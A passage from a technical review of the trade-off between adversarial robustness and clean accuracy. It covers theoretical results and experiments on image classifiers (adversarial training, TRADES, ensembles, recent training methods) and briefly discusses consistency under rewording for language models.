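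robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy can have at most 76 percent. At 95 percent clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95 percent, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

The proof works because the attack makes inputs from one class look exactly like inputs from the other. Take an example with label +1 whose x₁ is also +1. After the attack, its weak inputs follow the distribution for label −1. It now looks like an ordinary example with label −1 whose x₁ happens to be wrong, and the classifier has to treat the two alike. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose x₁ is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose x₁ is wrong. Then

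clean error = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p) × e₁ + p × e₂

An accurate classifier needs a low e₂, so it must follow the weak inputs when they disagree with x₁. The attack creates this disagreement in a share p of all examples, and the classifier gets these right only as often as it gets clean examples that look the same wrong. Since p is at least one half, the second expression is at most p/(1 − p) times the first.

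Tsipras and colleagues also prove how standard and adversarial training affect accuracy in this task if η is slightly larger (at least 0.4 with 100 weak inputs) and p is at most 0.975. Their classifier is linear and trained to get each label right by a margin. Standard training gives more than 99 percent clean accuracy and less than 1 percent robust accuracy. A weak input adds η times its weight to the right label's score on average, but the adversary can subtract at least twice as much, so adversarial training sets every weak input's weight to zero. Clean and robust accuracy are then both p.

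The same pattern appeared in real images, with a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The adversary could change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4 to 94.1 percent and raised robust accuracy from 13.7 to 76.1 percent. The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier must contain an error, because they put robust accuracy above clean accuracy. Adversarial training also reduced the sum of absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7 and gave no weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Weak clues therefore matter in a real task, at least for a linear model.

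### Alterations that change the right answer

The attack in this task is unusually strong, because it makes 100 of the 101 inputs look as if they came from the wrong class. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates relevant perturbations, which change the true class, from irrelevant ones, which don't. Liu counts the attack of Tsipras and colleagues as relevant. A change of 8 steps out of 255 to a photograph of a frog is irrelevant, since a person still sees a frog. If a budget allows relevant perturbations, some of the measured loss of accuracy comes from scoring the classifier against the original class after the true class has changed.

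Liu extends the construction to quantum classifiers, which label the state of a quantum system by measuring it. The conflict reappears when one reliable property of the state stays fixed and a disturbance reverses many weakly informative ones. Other disturbances produce no conflict. With probability q, depolarising noise replaces the state with a completely random one. For two classes, this changes an accuracy of A to (1 − q) × A + q/2, so the more accurate of two classifiers remains more accurate. A bit flip, which exchanges the two basic states, can reverse the classifiers' ranking only if it happens more than half the time, and a user who knew that it did could swap the labels.

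For two classes, Liu also relates accuracy under a disturbance to clean accuracy A and to the share of predictions that stay the same, A*:

accuracy under disturbance = A × A* + (1 − A) × (1 − A*)

If only 40 percent of predictions stay the same under the disturbance, raising clean accuracy from 90 to 95 percent lowers accuracy on the disturbed inputs from 42 to 41 percent. Liu states the formula for any number of classes, but it generally holds only for two, because with three or more a wrong label may change into another wrong label. The formula also assumes that right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change, which might be true of random noise but not of an adversary, who has no reason to correct a mistake.

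For irrelevant perturbations, Liu gives a limit of the same form as that of Tsipras and colleagues, but it can't hold in general. A classifier that labels every state correctly is still right after an alteration that leaves the true class unchanged, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. They call data r-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, there is a classifier with 100 percent accuracy on both unaltered inputs and inputs altered by less than r. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If someone alters a frog photograph by less than r, the result is still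 within r of a possible frog, the original. It is more than r from every possible truck, because the original was at least 2r away. The classifier therefore still labels it "frog". The classifier's scores, which are these distances divided by r, also have a local Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, so they change smoothly with the input.

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image collections, using the ℓ∞ distance on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. The table gives each distance as a multiple of the usual budget. The theorem applies if the multiple is above 2.

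| Images | Usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 7.4× | 8.1× |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.8× | 7.1× |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 3.0× | 3.5× |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 36× | 45× |

Yang and colleagues left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in some colour value, while the alterations usually considered change each value by at most 8 steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

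The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that it applies to unseen photographs. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. Suppose the task has 100 weak inputs, η = 0.3 and a budget of 0.6. The chance that two given examples with different labels are within 1.2 of each other, twice the budget, is less than one in a trillion trillion. In a sample of 50,000 examples, the closest such pair would be about 2 apart, more than three times the budget, which is roughly the ratio for SVHN. The examples are this far apart because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the input that differs most, and among 100 noisy inputs at least one nearly always differs a lot.

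Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their theorem covers all possible inputs, but they measured only a sample. They therefore claim only that high accuracy and robustness should both be possible on these test sets, since a broader claim would require assuming that the samples represent the full distribution. Their classifier also needs the distance from an input to every possible frog image, including those nobody has taken. A developer has only the training images, and a new frog image may be far from all of them.

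*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees with Yang and colleagues that the weak-clue conflict does not cause the observed trade-off. It proposes instead that the features useful for labelling are defined only locally, so any features valid everywhere would work less well on unaltered images.

Human vision is perhaps better evidence than the distances. People label slightly altered photographs correctly, so some robust procedure is at least as accurate as a person. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, but a network's last few percentage points of accuracy may still depend on features that an adversary can reverse.

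### Too few examples

Even if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, a developer may not have enough data to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses two clouds of points, one for each class, centred on θ* and −θ*. Each of the d coordinates of θ* is about 1 in size. The noise in each input is much larger, with a standard deviation on the order of d^(1/4), or about 7 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values. The adversary may shift each input by ε, which is at most 1/4. Since this is smaller than a typical coordinate of θ*, the clues still favour the correct class on average after an attack. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the shift was larger than the clues and reversed them.

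One labelled example is enough for 99 percent clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as its weights, which are θ* plus a lot of noise. On a new unaltered input, the noise mostly cancels out. An adversary can prevent this by shifting each coordinate of the input against the sign of its weight. The damage is again ε times the sum of absolute weights, and most of that sum is now noise.

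Averaging n examples makes the noise in the weights √n times smaller. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples bring the robust error down to 1 percent. They also prove that if the centre is random and there are fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error of any learning method is almost one half, about the same as always giving the same label.

This result involves no loss of clean accuracy, since the developer gets it even with too little data for robustness, and gets both with enough data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which a shortage of data makes adversarial training lower clean accuracy, even though a predictor exists that does well on both measures. The loss disappears if the developer labels extra unlabelled examples with a model trained the standard way,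 then trains a robust model on all the data. Raghunathan and colleagues suspect that a similar shortage causes the loss on CIFAR-10, where standard and adversarial training both reach 100 percent accuracy on the training images but differ by about 8 points on clean test images.

In the regression problem of Javanmard and colleagues, more data has the opposite effect. With fewer examples than weights, moderate adversarial training lowers the error on clean inputs because it shrinks weights that the data determine poorly, much as ridge regression does. With ten examples per weight, this benefit has almost disappeared, and stronger adversarial training soon raises the clean error. As the number of examples per weight grows without limit, adversarial training approaches the exact curve described above. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training of neural networks on handwritten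 digits improved clean accuracy with few images but reduced it with many.

More data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the problem Raghunathan and colleagues studied, because the best predictor, which unlimited data would reveal, is also robust. In linear regression, however, the best predictor for clean inputs is θ₀, which is vulnerable to altered inputs, and more data brings standard training closer to it.

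### Models that are too simple or too small

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a task in which the conflict depends on the type of classifier. Each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for the input's class slightly more than half the time. One training example is again enough for 99 percent clean accuracy. A linear classifier needs many more examples for robust accuracy, and for the largest alterations the proof covers, the number grows at least almost as fast as √d, where d is the number of coordinates. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes every alteration smaller than 1.

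Images of handwritten digits are similar to this task, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding step to a network for digits, it came close to the best robustness then known for a budget of 0.1. Rounding would work badly on colour photographs, where the intermediate values carry much of the information. A method that protects a digit classifier with almost no loss of accuracy may therefore be useless for photographs such as those in CIFAR-10.

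The number of parameters may matter too. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, a classifier with a smaller Lipschitz constant needs more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version of this result in 2021. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n noisy examples exactly, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about n × d, where d is the number of input values per example. With P parameters, the constant is at least on the order of √(nd/P). For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. This comparison is rough because the proof leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that a network can be large enough to fit its training data and still too small to do so with a small Lipschitz constant.

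Bubeck and Sellke's result applies only if the model fits the training labels more closely than their noise justifies. If one of two nearly identical photographs has the wrong label, an exact fit must change the model's scores steeply between them. A developer can avoid this by stopping training early and accepting some training error. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies such exact fits and reports numerical results suggesting that the best time to stop for robustness may be considerably before clean test error reaches its minimum. If so, the developer would have to give up some predictive fit that further training would have provided. Bubeck and Sellke's result also concerns the Lipschitz constant, not robust accuracy, which depends on the margins as well.

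### The assumptions and real photographs

Photographs violate several assumptions in these proofs. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the weak inputs are independent, so averaging 100 of them removes most of the noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often almost the same, so 3,072 colour values contain far fewer than 3,072 independent pieces of information. Schmidt and colleagues assume that each class forms a cloud around one centre, but frogs appear in different positions, sizes and colours, and an average of frog photographs doesn't look much like a frog. Javanmard and colleagues assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs, which poorly describes how pixels determine whether a photograph shows a frog. These proofs therefore can't be used to predict how many points of accuracy an image classifier must lose.

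The proofs suggest checking accuracy under attack on the training images, which should be low if the network is too small or too simple. Yang and colleagues report that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8 percent of the unaltered training images correctly and about 93 percent of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.5 and 43.5 percent. The network could be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but this didn't carry over well to new ones. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in generalisation, as in the results of Schmidt and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the amount of training data is very important for robust classification.

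This is still compatible with a conflict in the data. A network can also memorise labels for a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, and it would still do badly on new examples under attack. Better generalisation should eventually remove the loss of clean accuracy if limited data is the only cause, but not if the most accurate classifier depends on clues that changes within the budget can reverse. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, to TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output within the budget. At the strongest penalty they tested, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6 to 52.3 percent. Clean accuracy rose only from 84.5 to 84.7 percent, which was still about 9 points below standard training.

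## What experiments show about altered inputs

Proofs can show that a loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) is unavoidable in a constructed problem, but only experiments can measure the loss on photographs. The ideal experiment trains the same network twice on the same images, once the standard way and once to withstand alterations, and compares the clean accuracy of the two versions. In many published comparisons, the two networks also differ in size, training data or date, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the training method.

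### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a network to training images that an attack alters at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work builds on. They wrote the goal as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

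Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training image with label y, and δ is an alteration. L is the training loss, a smooth measure of error that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The inner problem looks for the most damaging alteration of each image, and the outer problem looks for weights that do well even on those. In practice the computer alternates between the two:

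1. It takes a small batch of training images and shifts each one by a random amount within the budget.
2. It runs projected gradient descent from there to raise the loss on each image. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255, Mądry and colleagues used seven repetitions with a step size of 2.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, just as standard training would do with unaltered ones.
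4. It goes on to the next batch. When an image comes round again, the search starts afresh, because the alterations that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Step 3 needs justification because the most damaging alteration depends on the weights, yet the update treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem implies that this still gives a valid direction if the function is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, since the networks are not smooth everywhere and the search is approximate, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

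The method also depends on the quality of the inner search. To test it, Mądry and colleagues took a few images and started the search from 100,000 random points around each. The alterations it found were far apart but raised the loss by nearly the same amount, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network. Their strongest attack left it with 45.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04 percent under the newer AutoAttack.

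Training against a weak search works much worse than training against a repeated one. When Mądry and colleagues altered the training images with a single large step, the network learned to recognise that narrow set of alterations. It did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness against the repeated search.

The full method lowered a network's clean accuracy from the 95.2 percent it reached under standard training to 87.3 percent, a loss of 7.9 points. The loss was far smaller on handwritten digits, where clean accuracy fell from 99.2 to 98.8 percent. The network still labelled 89.3 percent of the digits correctly under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the explanation that Schmidt and colleagues gave for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

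Network size also affected the results. Small networks for classifying digits could learn the task by standard training, but under adversarial training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned it under both kinds of training. Some of the accuracy lost in making networks robust may therefore come from using networks that are too small, as the proof by Bubeck and Sellke suggests.

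The 45.8 percent accuracy was measured against an adversary who has the network's weights. An adversary who lacks them can train a substitute network, alter images to fool it, and try those images on the original. The original's accuracy was 64.2 percent when the substitute was another adversarially trained copy, and 86.0 percent, only 1.3 points below clean accuracy, when the substitute was a copy with standard training. A developer who can keep the weights secret may therefore face a milder threat than the one behind the 45.8 percent figure, though an adversary could use a better substitute than those tested.

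### TRADES and the price of each point

The procedure above has no setting that says how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one in a method called TRADES. They begin by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. The two add up to the error under attack. The standard network on RobustBench, which fails on every image under attack, has a natural error of 5.2 percent and a boundary error of 94.8 percent. The figures for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues are 12.7 and 41.5 percent. Adversarial training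 thus cut the boundary error by more than half but more than doubled the natural error.

A computer can't minimise these shares directly, because they change in jumps as the weights change. TRADES replaces them with two smooth terms:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the maximum over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the network's output on the altered image differs from its output on the original. The weight on stability is set by 1/λ. As 1/λ approaches zero, TRADES becomes standard training. If it is very large, only stability counts, and a network that gives every image the same output does best. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sum of this form is an upper bound on the robust error when there are two classes. They use it for more classes without a proof.

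Adversarial training compares the model's output on the altered image with the correct label. The second term in TRADES compares that output with the model's output on the original image instead, so developers can compute this term on unlabelled photographs, which are much easier to collect. The inner search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the original image, because at the original itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

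Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and kept the other settings the same, which makes this a cleaner measurement of the trade-off than most later comparisons. The robust accuracies date from 2019 and come from a 20-step gradient attack, so AutoAttack would probably lower them. The last column of the table divides the gain in robust accuracy since the previous row by the loss of clean accuracy.

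| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.5 |

Early gains in robustness require giving up less clean accuracy per point than later ones. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises accuracy under attack by more than 11. Raising it from 3 to 5 loses 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gains less than one under attack. The curve has the same general shape as the exact one for linear regression. A developer who reads only the most robust figure in a paper will therefore see a much larger loss of clean accuracy per point of robustness than one who stops at a lower weight.

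On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1, the same increase in weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41 to 99.16 percent and raised robust accuracy from 91.09 to 95.65 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy fell so little because the digits are an easier task.

A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, reaches 95.29 percent clean accuracy with standard training. Trained using TRADES with a robustness weight of 1, it had 88.64 percent clean accuracy and 49.14 percent robust accuracy. With a weight of 6, it had 84.92 and 56.61 percent. TRADES with a weight of 1 was better on both measures than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.30 and 47.04 percent under the same type of attack. The loss of clean accuracy thus depends on the training method as well as on the amount of robustness. When the network trained with a weight of 6 was later tested with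 AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell to 53.08 percent.

Which weight is better can also depend on the attack. Against LBFGS, an older and weaker attack, the network with a weight of 1 kept 84.41 percent accuracy, while the one with a weight of 6 kept 81.58 percent. LBFGS rarely succeeded against either network, so most of their errors were ones they also made on unaltered images, and the network with better predictive fit was more accurate. Protecting a classifier against the worst case can therefore make it less accurate against the weaker attacks it may face in practice.

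### What 186 published models gave up

Papers on robust training usually compare a new robust network with older robust networks but not with a standard one. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models listed on RobustBench, across four settings. It takes each model's clean accuracy and separately subtracts the accuracy of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers) and the accuracy of the best standard model of any kind. One of the datasets, CIFAR-100, has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

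| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

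The average robust model trails a comparable standard network by 3.5 to 17.5 points and the best standard model by 7.7 to 29.5 points. The first range is closer to the loss from adversarial training alone, because the best standard models also have newer architectures, and some were trained on enormous extra collections of images.

Even so, this is a survey of published models, not a controlled experiment. The standard accuracies come from other papers and software collections, which used their own training recipes. Some of the mismatches make the loss of accuracy from robustness look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data, while many of the matched standard networks did not, and the ImageNet references come from an older recipe even though a better one exists. Two robust models beat their matched references by about 0.4 points each, which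 seems more likely to reflect weak references than robustness with no loss of accuracy.

The matching is also loose. Of the 184 models with a matched reference, 94 have only a proxy, a related architecture with a published accuracy. Proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 17.5 points with proxies and 14.0 without them, and part of the difference looks like a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13 percent clean accuracy and is listed as 20.21 points below its proxy, which puts the proxy at 95.34 percent. The same proxy is listed with exactly that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The gap would be 5.6 points if measured against the 80.75 percent that *VanillaBench* gives for another wide network on CIFAR-100. The upper end of the range is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0-point figure comes from only ten models. The ImageNet figure of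 8.5 points is the most dependable, because all 30 matches are exact and 29 of the 30 models used no extra data.

The figure captions contradict the tables, which are the better source for the numbers. One caption gives 64 percent as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ setting, but the tables give an average of 87.49 percent.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average for robust models rose from 62.56 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.35 percent for those published in 2024, while the best standard model rose only from 87.54 to 91.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, the average for robust models rose from 87.14 percent in 2018 to 91.42 percent in 2024.

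MeanSparse (2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal signals of a trained network, ranks first in all four settings. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, it reaches 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy, compared with 87.14 and 44.04 percent for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues on the same leaderboard. On ImageNet, MeanSparse reaches 78.80 and 62.12 percent. According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench had no model newer than 2024, so more recent methods have to be judged from their own papers.

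In the TRADES table, more robustness meant less clean accuracy within a single method. But in the seven years after 2017, the leading entries improved on both. The networks of 2017 were therefore well short of the best possible compromise, and much of the accuracy they gave up was an avoidable loss. The leading entry's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best standard CIFAR-10 model.

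### More images and larger networks

Extra training images account for part of the improvement. In late 2020, RobustBench listed two versions of WideResNet-70-16. The one trained without extra data had 85.29 percent clean and 57.14 percent robust accuracy, while the one trained with it had 91.10 and 65.87 percent. Under the ℓ2 budget, extra data raised the same architecture's clean accuracy from 90.90 to 94.74 percent and its robust accuracy from 74.50 to 80.53 percent. Both measures rose, as Raghunathan and colleagues would predict if a shortage of data causes much of the conflict between them.

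The extra images can be computer-generated. A WideResNet-34-10 trained partly on 10 million such images reached 86.68 percent clean and 60.27 percent robust accuracy, compared with 84.92 and 53.08 percent for the TRADES network of the same architecture. The two training methods also differed in other ways, so the images may not account for the whole improvement.

Extra images can also improve a standard network, so these gains may overstate how much the accuracy lost to robustness has shrunk. But a standard network already labels about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it could gain at most about 5 points. The robust WideResNet-70-16 gained 5.8 points, so the gap between standard and robust networks' accuracy must have narrowed.

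Larger networks help in a similar way. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied ordinary adversarial training to two architectures on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 reached 82.92 percent clean accuracy and 46.74 percent under AutoAttack, while the much larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49 and 50.96 percent. Compared with the standard accuracies that *VanillaBench* uses for these architectures, 93.02 and 96.0 percent, ResNet-18 lost 10.1 points of clean accuracy and WideResNet-28-10 lost 8.5. The larger network therefore reduced the loss by only 1.6 points, and it required more computation.

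The computation required is a serious limit, however. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as standard training, because each weight update requires several rounds of the inner search. Using a larger network and millions of extra images increases that time further, which may be feasible for CIFAR-10's tiny pictures but far too slow for larger ones.

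### Mixing a robust and a standard network

Another approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, use an ensemble of two, one trained for clean accuracy and the other for robustness. For each label the mixture computes

(1 − α) × the standard network's probability + α × the robust network's probability

and picks the label with the highest total. The difficulty is that nobody tells the mixture whether an image has been altered. It has to rely on the standard network for ordinary photographs and on the robust one for altered photographs without knowing which is which.

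Bai and colleagues found that robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, so their confidence helps show whether a prediction is correct. Standard networks under attack are often almost certain of a wrong label.

In the version of the rule that Bai and colleagues adopt, the standard network gives probability 1 to a single label. The mixture then chooses the robust network's label over the standard network's only if the robust network's probability for its own label exceeds its probability for the other by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 when α is 0.6. Suppose the standard network misclassifies an altered image of a frog as "truck", while the robust network gives "frog" 0.85 and "truck" 0.05. The difference is 0.80, so the mixture outputs "frog". Now suppose the standard network correctly classifies an unaltered image of a dog,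 while the robust network gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.35. The difference is only 0.10, so the mixture outputs "dog". If α were below one half, the threshold would be above 1 and the robust network could never override a wrong label from the standard network.

MixedNUTS then passes the robust network's scores through a nonlinear function with three parameters, which widens the gap between confident and unconfident predictions. A short search finds the parameter values that give the highest clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a chosen minimum. Neither network needs further training, and the user can still shift the balance later by changing α.

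On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best individual robust model and only 0.87 points less robust accuracy. At the time, it also had higher clean accuracy than every individual robust model on the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet leaderboards, and it was among the three most robust models on each. This is a much better tradeoff than developers can get by changing the weight in TRADES.

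Combining the networks loses a little robustness because, when an attack fools the standard network, the robust one has to be right by a wide margin, not just right. A standard network that assigns probability 1 to its prediction also has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. Bai and colleagues designed special attacks to get around this, but the true loss could still be larger than 0.87 points. Each prediction also requires running two networks.

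### Training methods of 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have tried to find out which part of adversarial training causes the loss of fit. In the most informative experiment in *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues studied training images close to the decision boundary. They counted an image as close if the network labelled it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the normal budget could change the label. They retrained ResNet-18 with much weaker alterations of these images, or none, and full-strength alterations of the rest. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitably weak alteration raised clean accuracy. When they instead weakened the alterations of images far from the boundary, robust accuracy fell sharply.

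So part of adversarial training's loss in clean accuracy brings no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-strength alterations of the close images force the boundary into complicated shapes that don't carry over to new images. Their method, RAAT, uses weaker alterations for these images and adds a penalty that makes the network's output change smoothly between two altered versions of the same image.

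The improvement is small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT had 83.69 percent clean accuracy and 47.94 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92 and 46.74 percent for ordinary adversarial training. The best of the other methods that Wang and colleagues ran themselves had 83.42 and 47.72 percent. RAAT beat that method by 0.27 and 0.22 points, while its own results varied by about 0.25 points across three runs. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, RAAT had slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training.

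Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, report larger gains. They train two copies of a network separately, one on clean images and one on altered images, instead of training one network on both. A third copy holds a running average of the two sets of weights. After 75 rounds of training, they periodically reset both copies to this average so that they don't drift too far apart for averaging to work. The developer keeps only the averaged network, which is no larger than the others. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training in the same paper. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with the ℓ∞ budget.

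| Images and network | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: robust | Generalist: clean | Generalist: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 | 44.37 | 89.09 | 46.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32 | 46.11 | 91.03 | 52.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 | 23.87 | 62.97 | 23.96 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74 | 25.64 | 66.66 | 26.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 | 65.48 | 35.88 |

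Generalist is better in every row, but its ImageNet gains, 1.5 points clean and 0.9 robust, are much smaller than most of its CIFAR gains. Some of the advantage may come from a weak baseline. Ordinary adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 44.37 percent robust accuracy in this paper and 46.74 percent in *Robust Alignment*. That 2.4-point difference between two versions of nominally the same method is larger than Generalist's 1.7-point gain in robust accuracy. A weak baseline is less likely to explain the 4.8-point gain in clean accuracy, because ordinary adversarial training had even lower clean accuracy in *Robust Alignment*.

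In the old TRADES table, a ResNet-18 trained with a weight of 0.2 reached 89.56 percent clean accuracy, about the same as Generalist, and kept 37.71 percent under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Generalist's 46.07 percent is therefore a real improvement at that level of clean accuracy. But its clean accuracy is about 4 points below the 93.02 percent that *VanillaBench* uses for a standard ResNet-18.

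Protecting a network against several kinds of alteration sacrifices more accuracy than protecting it against one. The only alterations used to train the networks in the table were ℓ∞ alterations. Adding a third copy trained on ℓ2 alterations raised the averaged ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.3 points against ℓ2 attacks, but lowered it by 2.8 points against ℓ∞ attacks and 1.1 points on unaltered images. The loss measured for one kind of alteration is therefore likely to understate the loss for a developer who doesn't know what form the alterations will take.

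Papers in this field often rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which can hide a tradeoff between the two. On CIFAR-100, RAAT came first among ten methods by this measure, with 58.53 percent clean and 25.65 percent robust accuracy. An older method called TE had 56.45 and 26.30 percent, so RAAT was 2.08 points better on clean accuracy and 0.65 points worse on robust accuracy. RAAT ranks higher because the average weights the two equally, but a developer who expects frequent attacks might prefer TE.

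### Rewording a question

These results are for image classifiers. For language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt, the altered inputs are different wordings of the same question. No simple distance like ℓ∞ measures how far apart two wordings are, so the perturbation budget is a list of changes that leave the right answer the same, such as replacing a word with a synonym or putting answer options on separate lines. A tester asks the same questions in each wording and compares the answers. As with repeated training runs, the answers can differ even when accuracy is equal.

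The scoring method can also create a spread when the answers haven't changed. For example, a model might choose the right option on 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions under each of two wordings. It always replies to the first wording with a single letter, but in 30 of its replies to the second it writes out the chosen option instead, and 24 of those 30 are right. A program that accepts only letters will report 80 percent accuracy for the first wording and 56 percent for the second. This 24-point spread matters to someone who feeds the replies into other software, but it doesn't reflect a difference in the model's knowledge. Scoring replies by their meaning would remove the spread, but if another language model does the scoring, its own mistakes may also depend on the wording.

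A developer could reduce genuine sensitivity by consistency training, which penalises a model for answering two wordings of a question differently. This penalty is the second term of TRADES, with reworded questions in place of altered images. It could raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in both wordings, 10 only in the first, 10 only in the second and 10 in neither, so its accuracy is 80 percent for each wording. If training makes the two answers always agree, accuracy rises to 90 percent if the model adopts the right answer whenever only one is right, and falls to 70 percent if it adopts the wrong one.

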